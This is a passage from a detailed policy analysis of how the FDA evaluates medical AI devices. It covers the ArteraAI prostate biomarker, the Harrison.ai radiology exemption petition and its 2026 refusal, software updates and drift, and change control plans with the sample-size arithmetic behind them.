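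The marker also did not clearly identify men who would live longer with treatment. Deaths from prostate cancer followed the same pattern as metastases, falling with treatment from 12.7% to 2.6% among marker-positive men and from 6.5% to 5.3% among marker-negative men, though the researchers counted any death after metastasis as a prostate cancer death. They found no significant interaction between the marker and treatment for overall survival (P = 0.23). The median age at enrolment was 71 and 78% of the deaths had other causes, which would hide even a real effect on survival. A rule that required proof of longer life would have rejected this marker, although most patients would consider avoiding metastatic cancer a benefit in itself.

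### When stored samples can replace a new trial

A new trial of the test would be slow. Suppose researchers randomised men to have hormone therapy either routinely or only if the marker was positive. If the two approaches were equally good, the researchers would need about 8,700 men in each group for an 80% chance of ruling out a rise in metastases of more than one percentage point. They would also have to wait 15 years, and by then Artera would surely have replaced the software.

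Using stored slides avoids the wait because doctors took the biopsies before treatment began. A locked program that uses only the slide and the patient's details at enrolment should give the same result today as it would have given then. Within each marker group, hormone therapy had been assigned at random. The comparison is therefore almost as fair as if every man had been tested on the day he joined, but only under certain conditions.

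The original trial must have randomised the treatment in question, and most participants must have usable samples. RTOG 9408 lacked usable slides for 19% of its men. These men were more likely than the rest to have a low level of PSA, a blood marker of prostate cancer, so the remaining men were not perfectly representative. However, the two treatment groups lost similar shares, so the missing slides probably didn't bias the comparison between them.

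Researchers must also fix the program, the cutoff and the analysis before they look at the outcomes, because with enough attempts they could find a "predictive" marker in any archive by chance. In *Validation of biomarkers to predict response to immunotherapy in cancer*, Dobbin, Cesano and colleagues (2016) treat locking the algorithm and testing it on outside data as central requirements. Spratt and colleagues did both. They describe the two statisticians who ran the validation as independent, but the paper lists both as Artera staff, and Artera paid for part of the study. This doesn't make the result wrong, but a regulator could reasonably ask an outside group to run the locked program.

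The men in RTOG 9408 had lower doses of radiation than many patients have now. If modern radiotherapy destroys more tumours by itself, the 10.5-point benefit of adding hormone therapy could be much smaller today. Researchers can't test this with slides from an old trial. The 2026 review *Advances in Precision Diagnostics and Personalized Therapeutics for Prostate Cancer* adds that trial archives may not reflect how ordinary laboratories prepare and scan tissue.

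The method works for Artera's marker because the marker affects patients only by guiding the choice of a treatment that the trial had already randomised. It would not work for most of the AI devices discussed so far. A sepsis alert works through a nurse's response, and archived records cannot show how nurses would have responded to alerts they never received. Polyp-marking software changes which growths the doctor removes, so old videos cannot show whether removing the extra ones would have prevented cancer.

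### What the FDA authorised in 2025

The FDA granted Artera's De Novo request on July 31, 2025, about eight months after receiving it. The authorised software, ArteraAI Prostate, estimates a man's 10-year risk of distant metastasis and of death from prostate cancer. It is for men aged 55 or older whose cancer has not spread and who are candidates for treatment or monitoring aimed at a cure. Its stated purpose is to help doctors with "prognostic risk-based decisions", and its indications for use do not include predicting who will benefit from hormone therapy.

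The evidence matched the claim. In a study of 886 patients at three American sites, 8.1% developed metastases within 10 years. The figure was 28.1% among men the software rated high-risk and 3.3% among those it rated low-risk, according to the FDA's decision summary. The study included only 72 African American men, and their results were less reassuring. Those rated low-risk had an estimated 9.0% chance of metastasis, higher than the average for the whole study.

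The agency reasoned that these forecasts "may help in reducing under or over treatment". That is plausible, since men at high risk usually have more to gain from treatment, as in the invented example above. But the agency is inferring benefit from risk, and the 2023 study is a reason for caution because the relative effect of hormone therapy seemed to differ between men. The 2023 trial evidence also does not apply directly to the authorised software, which uses only the slide images, because the 2023 model used clinical data as well.

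The De Novo decision created a class II device type for cancer prognosis from digital images. Makers of later devices of this type must provide clinical data that are independent of the training data and represent the intended patients, with results for relevant subgroups. These requirements are stricter than those many AI devices face, but they cover only clinical validity. In May 2026 the FDA cleared ArteraAI Breast, also with a prognostic claim, through the 510(k) pathway.

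Artera sells the predictive result in another product with a similar name, the ArteraAI Prostate Test. Hospitals send samples to the company's laboratory in Florida, which reports the patient's risk and whether hormone therapy is likely to help. A blog post written largely with chatbots, *(Superceded, Too Long) Artera AI Prostate Test (Documents, Links)* (2026), cites a disclaimer in the company's patient guide that the FDA has not cleared or approved this test. So a doctor who hears that the FDA has authorised "ArteraAI Prostate" could easily think the agency had endorsed the hormone therapy prediction.

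### Evidence since the 2023 study

Researchers have used stored samples to test related markers for two other treatment decisions. Armstrong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Development and Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Digital Pathology Biomarker*, studied men with high-risk cancer in a trial that compared 28 months of hormone therapy with four. Over 15 years, the longer course lowered the rate of metastasis by 14 percentage points among marker-positive men but did not lower it among marker-negative men (interaction P = 0.04). About a third of the 1,192 men were marker-negative, and such men might be able to avoid the extra two years of treatment.

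Parker, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Artificial Intelligence Prediction of Abiraterone Efficacy*, studied abiraterone, a costly drug that doctors add to hormone therapy for the most dangerous prostate cancers that have not spread. They applied an existing prognostic score, with a preset cutoff, to 1,137 men from two British trials. Among men with very high scores, abiraterone raised the share who were alive without metastases after five years from 62% to 81%. Among the others, the share rose only from 82% to 84% (interaction P = 0.02). A marker designed for prognosis can therefore also help predict who will benefit from a treatment. The researchers did this analysis after the trials had finished, so it needs confirmation.

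These results make the general approach more credible, but they don't replicate the 2023 finding about short-term hormone therapy, because they concern different treatments and different versions of the marker. The Cancer Letter's *Decipher prostate test predicts benefit from adding hormone therapy to radiation* (2026) reports that Decipher, a competing genomic test, predicted the benefit of short-term hormone therapy in a retrospective analysis of a trial with higher radiation doses. Artera's marker would be more convincing if it also predicted this benefit in a similar analysis.

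*Artificial Intelligence impact on decision-making regarding short-term ADT with prostate radiotherapy* (Wegener, Ng and colleagues, 2026) describes how doctors and patients used the test result, based on the first 200 men in an Australian study. Each man and his doctor made a provisional decision, saw the test report and then decided again. Of the 74 men who had first chosen hormone therapy, 52 changed their minds. Only three of the other 126 switched to having it.

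The test clearly influenced decisions, but the study had no control group, and its organisers ran it with Artera. They have not yet reported whether the men who skipped hormone therapy did as well as they would have with it. Only 15% of the men were marker-positive, compared with 34% in the 2023 validation, which suggests that today's patients differ from those in the old trial.

More surprisingly, 17 of the 30 marker-positive men declined hormone therapy. Among the 13 whose risk of metastasis was below 3%, 12 declined it. This was probably sensible, because cutting a 10-year risk of 2.6% by two thirds prevents fewer than two metastases per 100 men, and a man may prefer to avoid the side effects. Even when a marker passes the interaction test, a patient also needs to know his absolute risk to decide on treatment.

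A 2026 economic model, *Cost-effectiveness of an artificial intelligence predictive model for guiding androgen deprivation therapy*, estimated that using the test would save $12,296 per patient compared with following guidelines, and add an average of 0.01 quality-adjusted life years, or less than four days in full health. The model used data from RTOG 9408, so its estimate depends on the 2023 result and adds no independent support for it. Imaging Technology News' *First Patient Entrolled in DIRECT-AI Registry for Prostate Cancer Study* (2026) reports that Artera has begun a national registry to evaluate the test's clinical utility. A registry can record what doctors do after seeing the result, but showing that patients are better off will be difficult without a comparison group.

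### How high is the bar for biomarkers?

The case for treating algorithms like biomarkers depends on regulators holding biomarkers to a high standard. They come closest to doing so with companion diagnostics, which are tests that doctors need in order to use a particular drug safely and effectively. In 1998, for example, the FDA approved trastuzumab for breast cancer together with a test for HER2, after a randomised trial showed that the drug helped women whose tumours had too much HER2.

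Yet that trial enrolled only women with excess HER2, which Matsui calls an enrichment design. Such a trial can show that a drug works in marker-positive patients, but not that it fails in marker-negative ones, so it cannot measure the interaction. The FDA had a good biological reason to expect an interaction, because trastuzumab works by blocking HER2. Nobody has a comparable explanation for why a neural network's reading of a slide should predict the effect of hormone therapy, so it is fair to ask Artera for more statistical proof. But HER2, the standard example of a predictive biomarker, reached the market without the interaction test that Artera's marker passed in 2023.

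The FDA has accepted less evidence than this for other companion tests. Dobbin and colleagues describe one for PD-L1, a protein that helps to show which lung cancers will respond to the drug pembrolizumab. All 496 patients in the supporting study received the drug. The researchers chose a PD-L1 cutoff using about a third of the patients, checked it on the rest, and found that tumours with more PD-L1 were more likely to respond. This result is useful because few lung tumours shrink on their own, but the study could not show how patients would have fared on another treatment.

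Companion tests have an economic advantage over most AI devices because the drug company has to run a trial anyway, and testing the patients' tumours adds relatively little to the cost. Artera instead used publicly funded trials that had already finished. A company that makes warning scores or detection software usually has neither kind of trial to use.

Oncotype DX, which measures 21 genes in a breast tumour, has some of the best evidence of any cancer test. Its maker began selling it in 2004 to help women and their doctors decide on chemotherapy. Early evidence on chemotherapy came from stored samples. Dobbin and colleagues cite hazard ratios for distant recurrence of 0.26 among women with high scores and 1.31 among those with low scores. In other words, chemotherapy cut recurrence by about three quarters in the high-score group and showed no benefit in the low-score group. (Their table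 describes the ratio the other way round, which would mean that chemotherapy harmed the women with high scores, and is evidently a slip.)

The TAILORx trial then randomised about 6,700 women with mid-range scores to hormone therapy with or without chemotherapy. Hormone therapy alone worked about as well, although some women aged 50 or younger seemed to benefit from chemotherapy. Because of this trial, many women can now safely avoid chemotherapy. But its results came out in 2018, 14 years after the test went on sale, and the FDA had required none of this evidence.

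The FDA did not require it because Oncotype DX was a laboratory-developed test, meaning one designed and performed by a single laboratory. For decades the agency said it could regulate such tests as devices, but it mostly chose not to. Federal laboratory rules cover the quality of a laboratory's work, not whether a test's predictions help patients. In 2024 the FDA issued a rule to bring these tests under device regulation over four years, though it did not plan to require premarket review for most tests already on sale.

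On March 31, 2025, a federal court in Texas struck the rule down. The court held that laboratory-developed tests are professional services rather than devices, so Congress had not given the FDA authority over them. The agency withdrew the rule that September.

"The biomarker standard" can therefore mean a randomised trial, a study in which everyone takes the drug, or no FDA review at all. The 2019 proposal uses the most demanding version, and Artera's experience shows that an algorithm can meet much of it when the right archive exists. But if the FDA required proof of clinical benefit for AI devices alone, Artera could keep selling its hormone therapy prediction as a laboratory test.

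## The 2026 refusal to exempt radiology AI from review

If a new program would help patients, they go without it while its maker gathers evidence. Harrison.ai, an Australian company that makes software for reading scans, raised this complaint in October 2025, when it petitioned the FDA to let makers with one cleared product sell similar ones without review. The FDA refused on April 1, 2026. The dispute was only about the existing 510(k) review, which requires far less than proof of clinical benefit. But delay is also the main objection to requiring that proof, which would usually make patients wait longer.

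### What Harrison.ai asked for

The petition covered software that detects or diagnoses disease on scans, and triage software, which alerts staff to urgent ones. The company's announcement, *Harrison.ai Submits FDA Petition to Increase US Access to Innovative Radiology AI*, puts these products at about 15% of the clearances on the FDA's AI list. The FDA published the terms in the Federal Register (2025), and the American College of Radiology (2026), the main American association of radiologists, described the new safeguards in its comments. A maker could skip 510(k) review for a new product on these conditions:

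- It already had a 510(k) clearance for a related product. Only a triage clearance would count for new triage software, but a clearance for any of the detection or diagnosis software would count for all of it.
- It had a plan for monitoring the product's performance after sale.
- It put the instructions inside the software and let hospitals export the results.
- It sold the product only to sites that trained their staff to use it, and whose users could interpret the images without it.

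The products would have stayed in class II, and makers would still have had to meet the existing special controls, including those on testing. But the FDA would not have checked the results before a product went on sale. Harrison.ai also wanted makers to have more freedom in how they tested.

By law, the petition would have been granted automatically if the FDA had not answered within 180 days. STAT's *A provocative proposal asks the FDA to let some AI devices* (2026) reported that the agency appointed a former executive of a Harrison.ai subsidiary to run the office that informs its AI policy while it was considering the petition. The Trump administration had also promised to remove barriers for AI companies, so a refusal was far from certain.

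### The case for faster access

Citing its petition, Harrison.ai says in *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* that the United States could be short of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033 and that AI currently assists with only about 1% of the country's diagnostic radiology tasks. The company also says that a chest X-ray taken at night in a rural area may go unread until much later, and that software could help doctors find disease while it is still treatable.

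Dreyer and Hillis, two doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital, made the fullest case for the petition after the refusal, in *The FDA's AI Double-Talk* (RealClearHealth, 2026). They disclosed board and research ties to Harrison.ai. They wrote that the company's chest X-ray software can identify 124 findings abroad but only five in the United States. They also cited a review in which 97% of AI devices for eye care were available in the European Union and 8% in the United States. DermaSensor, a skin-cancer device for primary care, reached Europe and Australia three years before the FDA authorised it.

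The gap in findings arises because testing software for more findings can require many more scans. For detection software, the FDA often expects a reader study that compares radiologists with and without the program. If the study needs 100 scans showing each finding, five findings would need at most 500 such scans, but 124 could need up to 12,400, and some of those conditions are rare. A company may therefore seek clearance for a few common findings and switch off the rest, even though a radiologist reading a chest X-ray has to look for all of them.

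These are real drawbacks, but the comparisons with Europe measure only which products are on sale, not whether the other 119 findings help patients or mostly produce false alarms. Review also can't be the only obstacle to adoption. The FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices through 510(k) in 2025, according to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. If AI still assists with only 1% of tasks, many hospitals must be choosing not to buy or use the products available to them.

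Harrison.ai's own evidence is mostly about speed and accuracy. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) describes new software that drafts a radiologist's report. In a pilot study, it cut reporting time by 49%. In a separate internal test, the drafts included an average of 63% of the abnormalities that a radiologist working alone had missed. These gains would be valuable during a shortage of radiologists, but a radiologist may reject a correct draft or accept a wrong one, and neither test tracked patient outcomes.

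### What the comments said

Most of the more than 45 comments opposed the petition. Lunit, another maker of radiology AI, was among the supporters. Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices* quotes the company as saying that, for experienced makers, repeating the process for each minor update or new type of lesion brings "diminishing returns for safety". Quibim, which also makes radiology AI, supported the petition on the condition that it came with stronger safeguards.

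Opponents disputed the idea that one clearance shows a company can be trusted with the next product. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2026) pointed out that a mammography program and a lung nodule program deal with different patients and very different images, and that the software's failures may go unnoticed because a missed tumour doesn't look like a malfunction. RevealDx, a maker that had just won a clearance itself, urged the FDA to reject the whole petition. Ravi Parikh, who co-wrote the 2019 proposal, told STAT that the exemption could be a "Trojan horse". A company might get clearance for a program that finds lung nodules and then release one for an unrelated heart condition.

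Some opponents of the exemption overstated how demanding the existing review is. RSNA warned that without review, devices could reach patients without enough evidence of "reliability or clinical benefit", but 510(k) review rarely requires evidence of benefit. The National Center for Health Research, a think tank, took a position closer to the 2019 proposal in its *NCHR Written Comment on Exempting AI and Computer-Assisted Medical Devices* (2026). It argued that accuracy is not the same as clinical benefit, citing the history of mammography CAD. If the FDA granted exemptions, the center wanted makers of tools that guide clinical decisions to show better outcomes for patients, which would have required stronger evidence for exempt products than for reviewed ones.

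The American College of Radiology opposed the petition but also listed ten changes that the FDA should make if it granted an exemption. The most important would have narrowed the first condition by requiring a company's earlier clearance to be for the same type of device, similar technology and a similar kind of image. For example, a clearance for chest X-ray software would not count towards chest CT software, but one for chest CT software could count towards abdominal CT software. The college's members worried that companies would otherwise seek an easy first clearance just to qualify for exemptions on harder products.

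The college also wanted public summaries of each exempt product, because exempt products would no longer have FDA 510(k) summaries. Researchers who count how many devices have clinical evidence rely heavily on those summaries. Another condition was that every site using an exempt product join a national registry that compares performance between hospitals. The college runs such a registry, so it had an interest in this, but the idea is sound. Its members also worried that clinics would have to do the checking that the FDA would no longer do, without being paid for it.

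### Why the FDA refused

The FDA may exempt a class II device if review is not necessary to assure its safety and effectiveness. It considers, among other things, whether users would readily notice a harmful change in the device. The petition argued that radiologists would, because they look at the images themselves. The agency replied that a radiologist often can't tell whether the software is right before acting on its output. When a program flags a spot on a mammogram, for example, the radiologist may need a biopsy to find out.

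The FDA also rejected the argument that manufacturers' experience justified an exemption. It wrote that a 510(k) clearance "may not reflect that a manufacturer is proficient" in the processes behind even the cleared device. The agency had put every product it cleared under one CAD product code over several years on hold during review, in each case partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of the makers already had a CAD product on the market.

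A hold is a request for more information, not a rejection. In one such letter, to the maker of a program called CT Cardiomegaly, the FDA wrote that it would wait for "a complete response to the attached deficiencies". Harrison.ai draws the opposite lesson from the same statistic, arguing that if even experienced companies always fall short, the FDA's expectations should be reexamined. Both readings are possible. As Carey reports it, the figure covers only products that the FDA eventually cleared, so it doesn't show how many bad ones the review kept out. It would help to know how often makers had to change their software or narrow their claims, rather than just supply more paperwork.

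The petition had also argued that these devices cause few reported injuries. According to Aguilar (2026), in *FDA rejects proposal to deregulate AI devices*, the agency answered that performance failures such as false positives don't appear in the records as adverse events, and that the review itself may be one reason problems are rare. The FDA also objected that each maker would decide what its own postmarket plan needed to contain. It suggested change control plans instead, which let a maker get planned updates authorised in advance.

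### The proposal of January 2021

The Department of Health and Human Services had already proposed a broader exemption on January 15, 2021, in the last days of the first Trump administration. It would have permanently ended 510(k) review for many products, including several kinds of radiology AI. Health Imaging's *Health tech experts caution FDA against waiving regulatory review* puts the number at 91. The government had waived review of these products during the COVID-19 emergency, and the department argued that they were rarely associated with adverse events.

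The Biden administration withdrew the proposal that April. AuntMinnie reports that officials found errors in it, a lack of scientific support and no sign that the department had consulted the FDA. Critics had also pointed out that few reports of harm may only mean that people don't report harm. Harrison.ai's petition was more careful, since it applied only to companies with a clearance and offered monitoring in return. But it relied on some of the same evidence, and the FDA turned it down under a Trump administration.

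### Harrison.ai's response

Harrison.ai said the petition had put the innovation gap on the public record, and that commenters broadly agreed the gap was real and was hurting patients. That overstates the agreement, since the Coalition for Health AI told the FDA that the agency's current framework "is working". Harrison.ai welcomed change control plans but said they don't solve its main problem, because bringing a program that detects many findings to market still requires the same evidence.

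It backed three suggestions from the comments. The first was to accept tests of the software alone in place of reader studies. The American College of Radiology was open to something similar if only qualified readers used the product. Replacing reader studies this way would be a mistake for detection software. Mammography CAD marked many cancers correctly but did not help radiologists in ordinary clinics find more of them, and a test of the software alone could not have shown that.

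Harrison.ai's other suggestions were better. It wanted the FDA to accept more data from other countries and to count time saved as a benefit. Foreign data can be very informative, as the Swedish MASAI trial was, if American clinics would use the software in a similar way. Saving time is very valuable where radiologists are scarce, as long as accuracy holds up. The company also asked the FDA to record how often makers remove findings from a product in response to the agency's feedback, which would take little effort and show how much the review restricts products.

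The existing route remains open to newer technology. In September, the FDA cleared a chest X-ray program built on a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026).

### When is waiting worth it?

Suppose a regulator has to choose between letting a tool go on sale now and making patients wait for a trial. The choice depends on five quantities:

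- *p* is the chance that the tool helps patients.
- *b* is the good it does each year if it helps.
- *h* is the harm it does each year if it doesn't, for example through needless biopsies.
- *T* is the number of years that the trial delays its sale.
- *D* is the number of years that a useless tool would stay in use before somebody withdrew it.

If the regulator waits, the expected loss is *pbT*, because patients have a chance *p* of going without a good tool for *T* years. If it allows the tool now, the expected loss is (1−*p*)*hD*. Waiting is better when (1−*p*)*hD* is greater than *pbT*, assuming the trial's result is correct. The table uses two sets of invented values, with benefit and harm measured in years of healthy life across the country.

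| | Promising tool, quick withdrawal | Doubtful tool, slow withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it helps (*p*) | 70% | 30% |
| Yearly benefit if it helps (*b*) | 100 | 100 |
| Yearly harm if it doesn't (*h*) | 40 | 40 |
| Delay for a trial (*T*) | 3 years | 3 years |
| Time to withdraw a useless tool (*D*) | 3 years | 9 years |
| Expected loss from waiting | 210 | 90 |
| Expected loss from selling now | 36 | 252 |
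| Better choice | Sell now | Wait |

Mammography CAD had been on sale for about nine years before the first large study in ordinary clinics found it inadequate. If *D* is nine years and *b*, *h* and *T* have the table's values, waiting is better for any tool with less than a 55% chance of helping. If regulators could cut *D* to three years, waiting would be better only for tools with less than a 29% chance.

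This is the best argument for the petition. Monitoring that quickly caught useless tools would justify selling many tools earlier. But American monitoring is weak. PAIR Center's *A Provocative Proposal Asks the FDA to Let Some AI Devices* (2026), an excerpt from the STAT article, cites a 2024 report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, in which the FDA considered its own surveillance "inadequate". Monitoring accuracy also can't show whether an accurate program helps anyone.

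Of the five quantities, *T* is the easiest to estimate. MASAI took almost five years, while a trial that measured time to treatment might take one year. Nobody knows *b* or *p* for most AI devices, because so few have been tested in trials that measured patients' health. Harm is hard to measure when false alarms go unreported, and comparing a needless biopsy with a delayed diagnosis is partly a matter of values. *D* could be much longer than nine years, since CAD stayed on sale after the studies came out.

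The formula also leaves out some important effects. A company may abandon a good product rather than pay for a trial, leaving patients to wait indefinitely. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that poorly judged rules could delay access and discourage investment. But selling a tool first can make it harder to test later, because hospitals come to depend on it, as they did with Epic's sepsis alerts.

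The delay that Harrison.ai complained about is shorter than the one in the table. Innolitics records that one program for finding lung nodules on chest X-rays took 447 days to clear in 2021. This is only one case, but with a delay of that length, the expected loss from waiting falls to about 37 for the doubtful tool, and the review would be worthwhile if it stopped just 15% of the useless tools. For the promising tool, the loss from waiting would be about 86, so even a perfect review would do patients more harm than good.

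A 510(k) review can stop inaccurate programs, but it lets through accurate ones that don't help patients. The FDA's refusal therefore gives only limited support to a benefit requirement, which would add a longer delay in order to catch the programs the current review misses.

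## Software updates and the evidence behind the earlier version

A software maker may also replace its product before a long trial ends, a problem drug makers rarely face because a drug's molecule stays the same. The FDA cleared a newer version of Transpara, for example, more than a year before the MASAI trial reported its final results. If a product changes every two years, a five-year trial will always end after the tested version has been replaced. If a result applies only to the version tested, a rule requiring a trial for every version would leave hospitals either using old software while a better version waited or using the new version without proof that it helps.

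This is a strong objection to requiring a separate trial for each version. Drug regulators don't always require a new trial either. A company that makes a generic drug shows that its tablet delivers about the same amount of the active ingredient into the blood as the original, and regulators infer that it has the same benefit. An equally cheap test for software would solve much of the problem, but it is harder to design because two programs can be equally accurate and still flag different patients.

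### Fixed models, periodic updates and continuous learning

A fixed or "locked" model gives the same output for the same input until its maker replaces it. With periodic updates, the maker retrains the model, tests it and releases a new version, perhaps once a year. A continuously learning model changes itself as new data arrive, without anyone approving each change.

A trial can test a fixed model exactly as hospitals will use it. If the model is updated periodically, someone has to show that a trial of one version is evidence about the next. Continuous learning is the hardest case, because the model may differ between two patients in the same trial. With local retraining, which Epic offers for its sepsis model, every hospital may end up with its own version.

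### Drift in software that has not changed

A model's performance can decline even when the model is locked. Suppose a program finds 95% of large tumours and 70% of small ones. If 80% of the tumours in a clinic are large, its overall sensitivity is 90%. If the clinic starts screening people more often and only half the tumours are large, sensitivity falls to 82.5%. Statisticians call this covariate shift, meaning that the mix of patients or images has changed. A new scanner can have the same effect.

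In concept drift, the meaning of the data changes. A warning score may rely on doctors ordering a certain blood test only when they are worried. If the hospital begins ordering the test for everyone, the score will raise many more false alarms.

The same software can also perform very differently in different places, as Epic's sepsis model did. *Regulatory oversight, causal inference, and safe and effective health care machine learning* (Stern and Price, 2019) suggests this is partly because developers often train models to find patterns that predict an outcome, whether or not they cause it. Such patterns may not hold in another hospital.

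This problem also affects some drugs, such as antibiotics, which work less well as bacteria become resistant. Device regulation does little to address it. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged. The FDA's 2025 draft guidance on AI devices does discuss monitoring plans to detect drift, according to *From Bench to Bedside*. Congress has also told the FDA to report on whether it needs new legal powers to monitor these devices after sale.

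### The lockdown dilemma

*Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2019) describes a choice regulators face. If a regulator authorises only the version it reviewed, the software cannot learn from new patients or adapt to new conditions, though doing so is much of the point of machine learning. If the regulator lets the software change, doctors will soon be using a version it never evaluated.

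Babic and colleagues argue that choosing between locked and adaptive software does not address the main risks, because drift and instability affect both kinds. In unstable software, a small difference in the input produces a very different result, so similar patients are treated differently. Technology Networks' *Keeping Algorithms on Lockdown* quotes the researchers' warning that unnoticed updates or new types of data can cause "large and costly mistakes". The researchers wanted regulators to concentrate on continuous monitoring and spend less effort on plans for future changes.

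A locked program needs monitoring too. But unlike monitoring, an advance plan sets the standard for an update before the maker has seen the results. A company that has already built an update has a strong incentive to choose a measure that makes the update look good.

### Why the FDA gave up on precertification

Another way to handle frequent updates is to review the company instead of every version. The FDA explored this in a pilot launched in 2017 with nine participants. Its staff appraised how each organisation designed, tested and maintained software. Under the full scheme, organisations that did well would have had a shorter review of each product and would have monitored the product's performance after sale. The FDA tried the approach on past submissions and on mock applications that ran alongside real ones, but did not use the results in any actual decision.

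The FDA ended the Pre-Cert pilot in September 2022, mainly for legal reasons, which it explained in *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022). The pilot had only nine participants because federal paperwork rules require special approval before an agency can put identical questions to ten or more. The FDA could formally use the new approach only in De Novo review, so few products were eligible. Any special controls it wrote for them would also have applied to later devices from companies outside the pilot. RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* mentions that an expert who had warned early on that the agency lacked the necessary authority felt vindicated.

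New legislation would not have solved every problem, because the FDA also found that appraising a company could not replace clinical review of the product for all moderate-risk devices. The agency had collected 250 indicators and metrics of good software development in nine categories, such as complaints, defects and security, but none of the categories was patients' health. A company can fix bugs within hours and still sell an alarm that gives nurses no new information. The FDA used similar reasoning when it refused Harrison.ai's petition in 2026.

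### How a change control plan works

Congress chose a narrower solution in December 2022. The U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs* lets a manufacturer submit a plan of future changes with its device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. The device must already be safe and effective without the changes, so a company cannot get a weak product authorised by promising to improve it. For devices that go through 510(k), the changed device must also remain substantially equivalent to its predicate.

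The details are in the FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the agency reissued in August 2025. The process has five steps, and the first three produce the three parts of the plan:

1. The maker describes the specific changes it intends to make, such as retraining on more data or adding a new type of scanner. It states how often it expects to update the software, whether people or the software itself will make the changes, and whether every hospital will get the same ones.
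2. It writes a modification protocol, which covers how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and inform users. The protocol sets the pass mark for each change.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, both separately and together.
4. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device.
5. The maker builds an update and tests it against both the original version and the latest one. If the update passes, the maker can release it. If it fails, the maker records the failure and does not release it.

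Comparing each update with the original version helps prevent a gradual decline in sensitivity. If each update were instead compared with the last one and allowed to be 4 points less sensitive, three updates could lower a program's sensitivity from 90% to 78% without any of them failing. Small losses could still add up over several clearances, because once the FDA clears an updated version in a later submission, that version can serve as a predicate.

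A maker usually needs a new submission for a significant change that is not in the plan, for a planned change made by a different method, and for a change to the plan itself. In one hypothetical example in the guidance, software sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. The maker may retrain it to reduce false alarms if sensitivity stays within a set margin. If the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins, the maker must return to the FDA before making that claim. In another example, the maker can extend a program that analyses skin lesions to new smartphones with suitable cameras, but a version for patients to use themselves needs a new review.

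The FDA will consider plans for continuous learning, but it warns that automatic updates are more complex and suggests setting limits on how far the software can change. The EU's AI Act has a similar exception for changes the maker defined in advance, according to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, though the law doesn't specify how much detail the maker must give.

### How many devices have a plan

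Few makers have used this option. *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them (5.4%) had a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). Public documents listed the planned changes for 90% of the plans, but for only 72% did they include all the elements the researchers looked for.

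*Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 34 devices with such plans by April 2026. The FDA had cleared 22 of these in 2025, so use is growing. But none of the public summaries described continuous monitoring or how much drift would prompt the maker to retrain the model.

Neither study reports a plan that tests updates on patient outcomes. Such a plan could exist, because the public summaries leave out a lot. Only one of the six hypothetical examples in the FDA's guidance uses patient outcomes to evaluate an update. In that example, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings for patients with a particular condition, then checks the new recommendations against outcomes and adverse events. The other five use accuracy, false alarms or speed.

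Plans therefore tend to preserve the kind of evidence the original device had. If the FDA authorised a device because it was accurate, the plan keeps it accurate. If Congress required proof of benefit for the original, the plan could require each update to preserve the features that produced the benefit.

### When a benefit carries over

Whether a new version keeps the earlier version's benefit depends on what changed. Retraining the model may barely alter its results, while a small change to an alarm threshold can greatly change how many alarms a nurse has to respond to during a shift.

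| Change | How the benefit could be lost | Reasonable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining, with the same inputs and use | The software finds milder cases and misses serious ones | Both versions tested on the same cases, with results by severity |
| A new scanner or camera | Accuracy falls on the new images | A test on images from the new equipment |
| A lower alarm threshold | Staff get more alerts and begin to ignore them | A study of how staff respond |
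| A new role, such as deciding whether a second radiologist reads a scan | The benefit depends on a different action | A new controlled comparison in real care |

The first two changes suit a bridging test, which compares the new version's accuracy with that of the version tested in the trial. The last two affect what people do, so a bridging test on stored data is not enough.

### How large a bridging test has to be

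Suppose that a trial has shown that version 1 helps patients, and that its sensitivity is about 90%. The maker wants to show that version 2 has not lost as much as 5 percentage points. It accepts a 2.5% chance of passing a version that has lost 5 points, and wants an 80% chance of passing one that is just as good. If it tests the versions on separate groups of patients, it needs this many people with the disease in each group:

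(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 565

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the two chances the maker has chosen, and 0.9 × 0.1 measures how much the results vary from patient to patient. The maker needs about 1,130 diseased cases. If 1% of people screened have the disease, it would have to screen about 113,000 people, though it could use stored cases instead.

Testing both versions on the same cases usually takes far fewer cases than testing them on separate groups, where one version may look worse only because it got harder cases. When both versions read the same scans, they face the same hard cases, and only the cases on which they disagree show a difference between them. The calculation then uses the share of diseased cases on which the versions disagree in place of 2 × 0.9 × 0.1.

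| Share of diseased cases on which the versions disagree | Diseased cases needed in total |
|---|---|
| 5% | about 157 |
| 10% | about 314 |
| 18% (the versions' errors are unrelated) | about 565 |

IMVARIA used this method for Fibresolve, a program that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs, from CT scans. The FDA had authorised it with a change control plan. Version 2 uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity as well as the scan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Some of the researchers work for IMVARIA.

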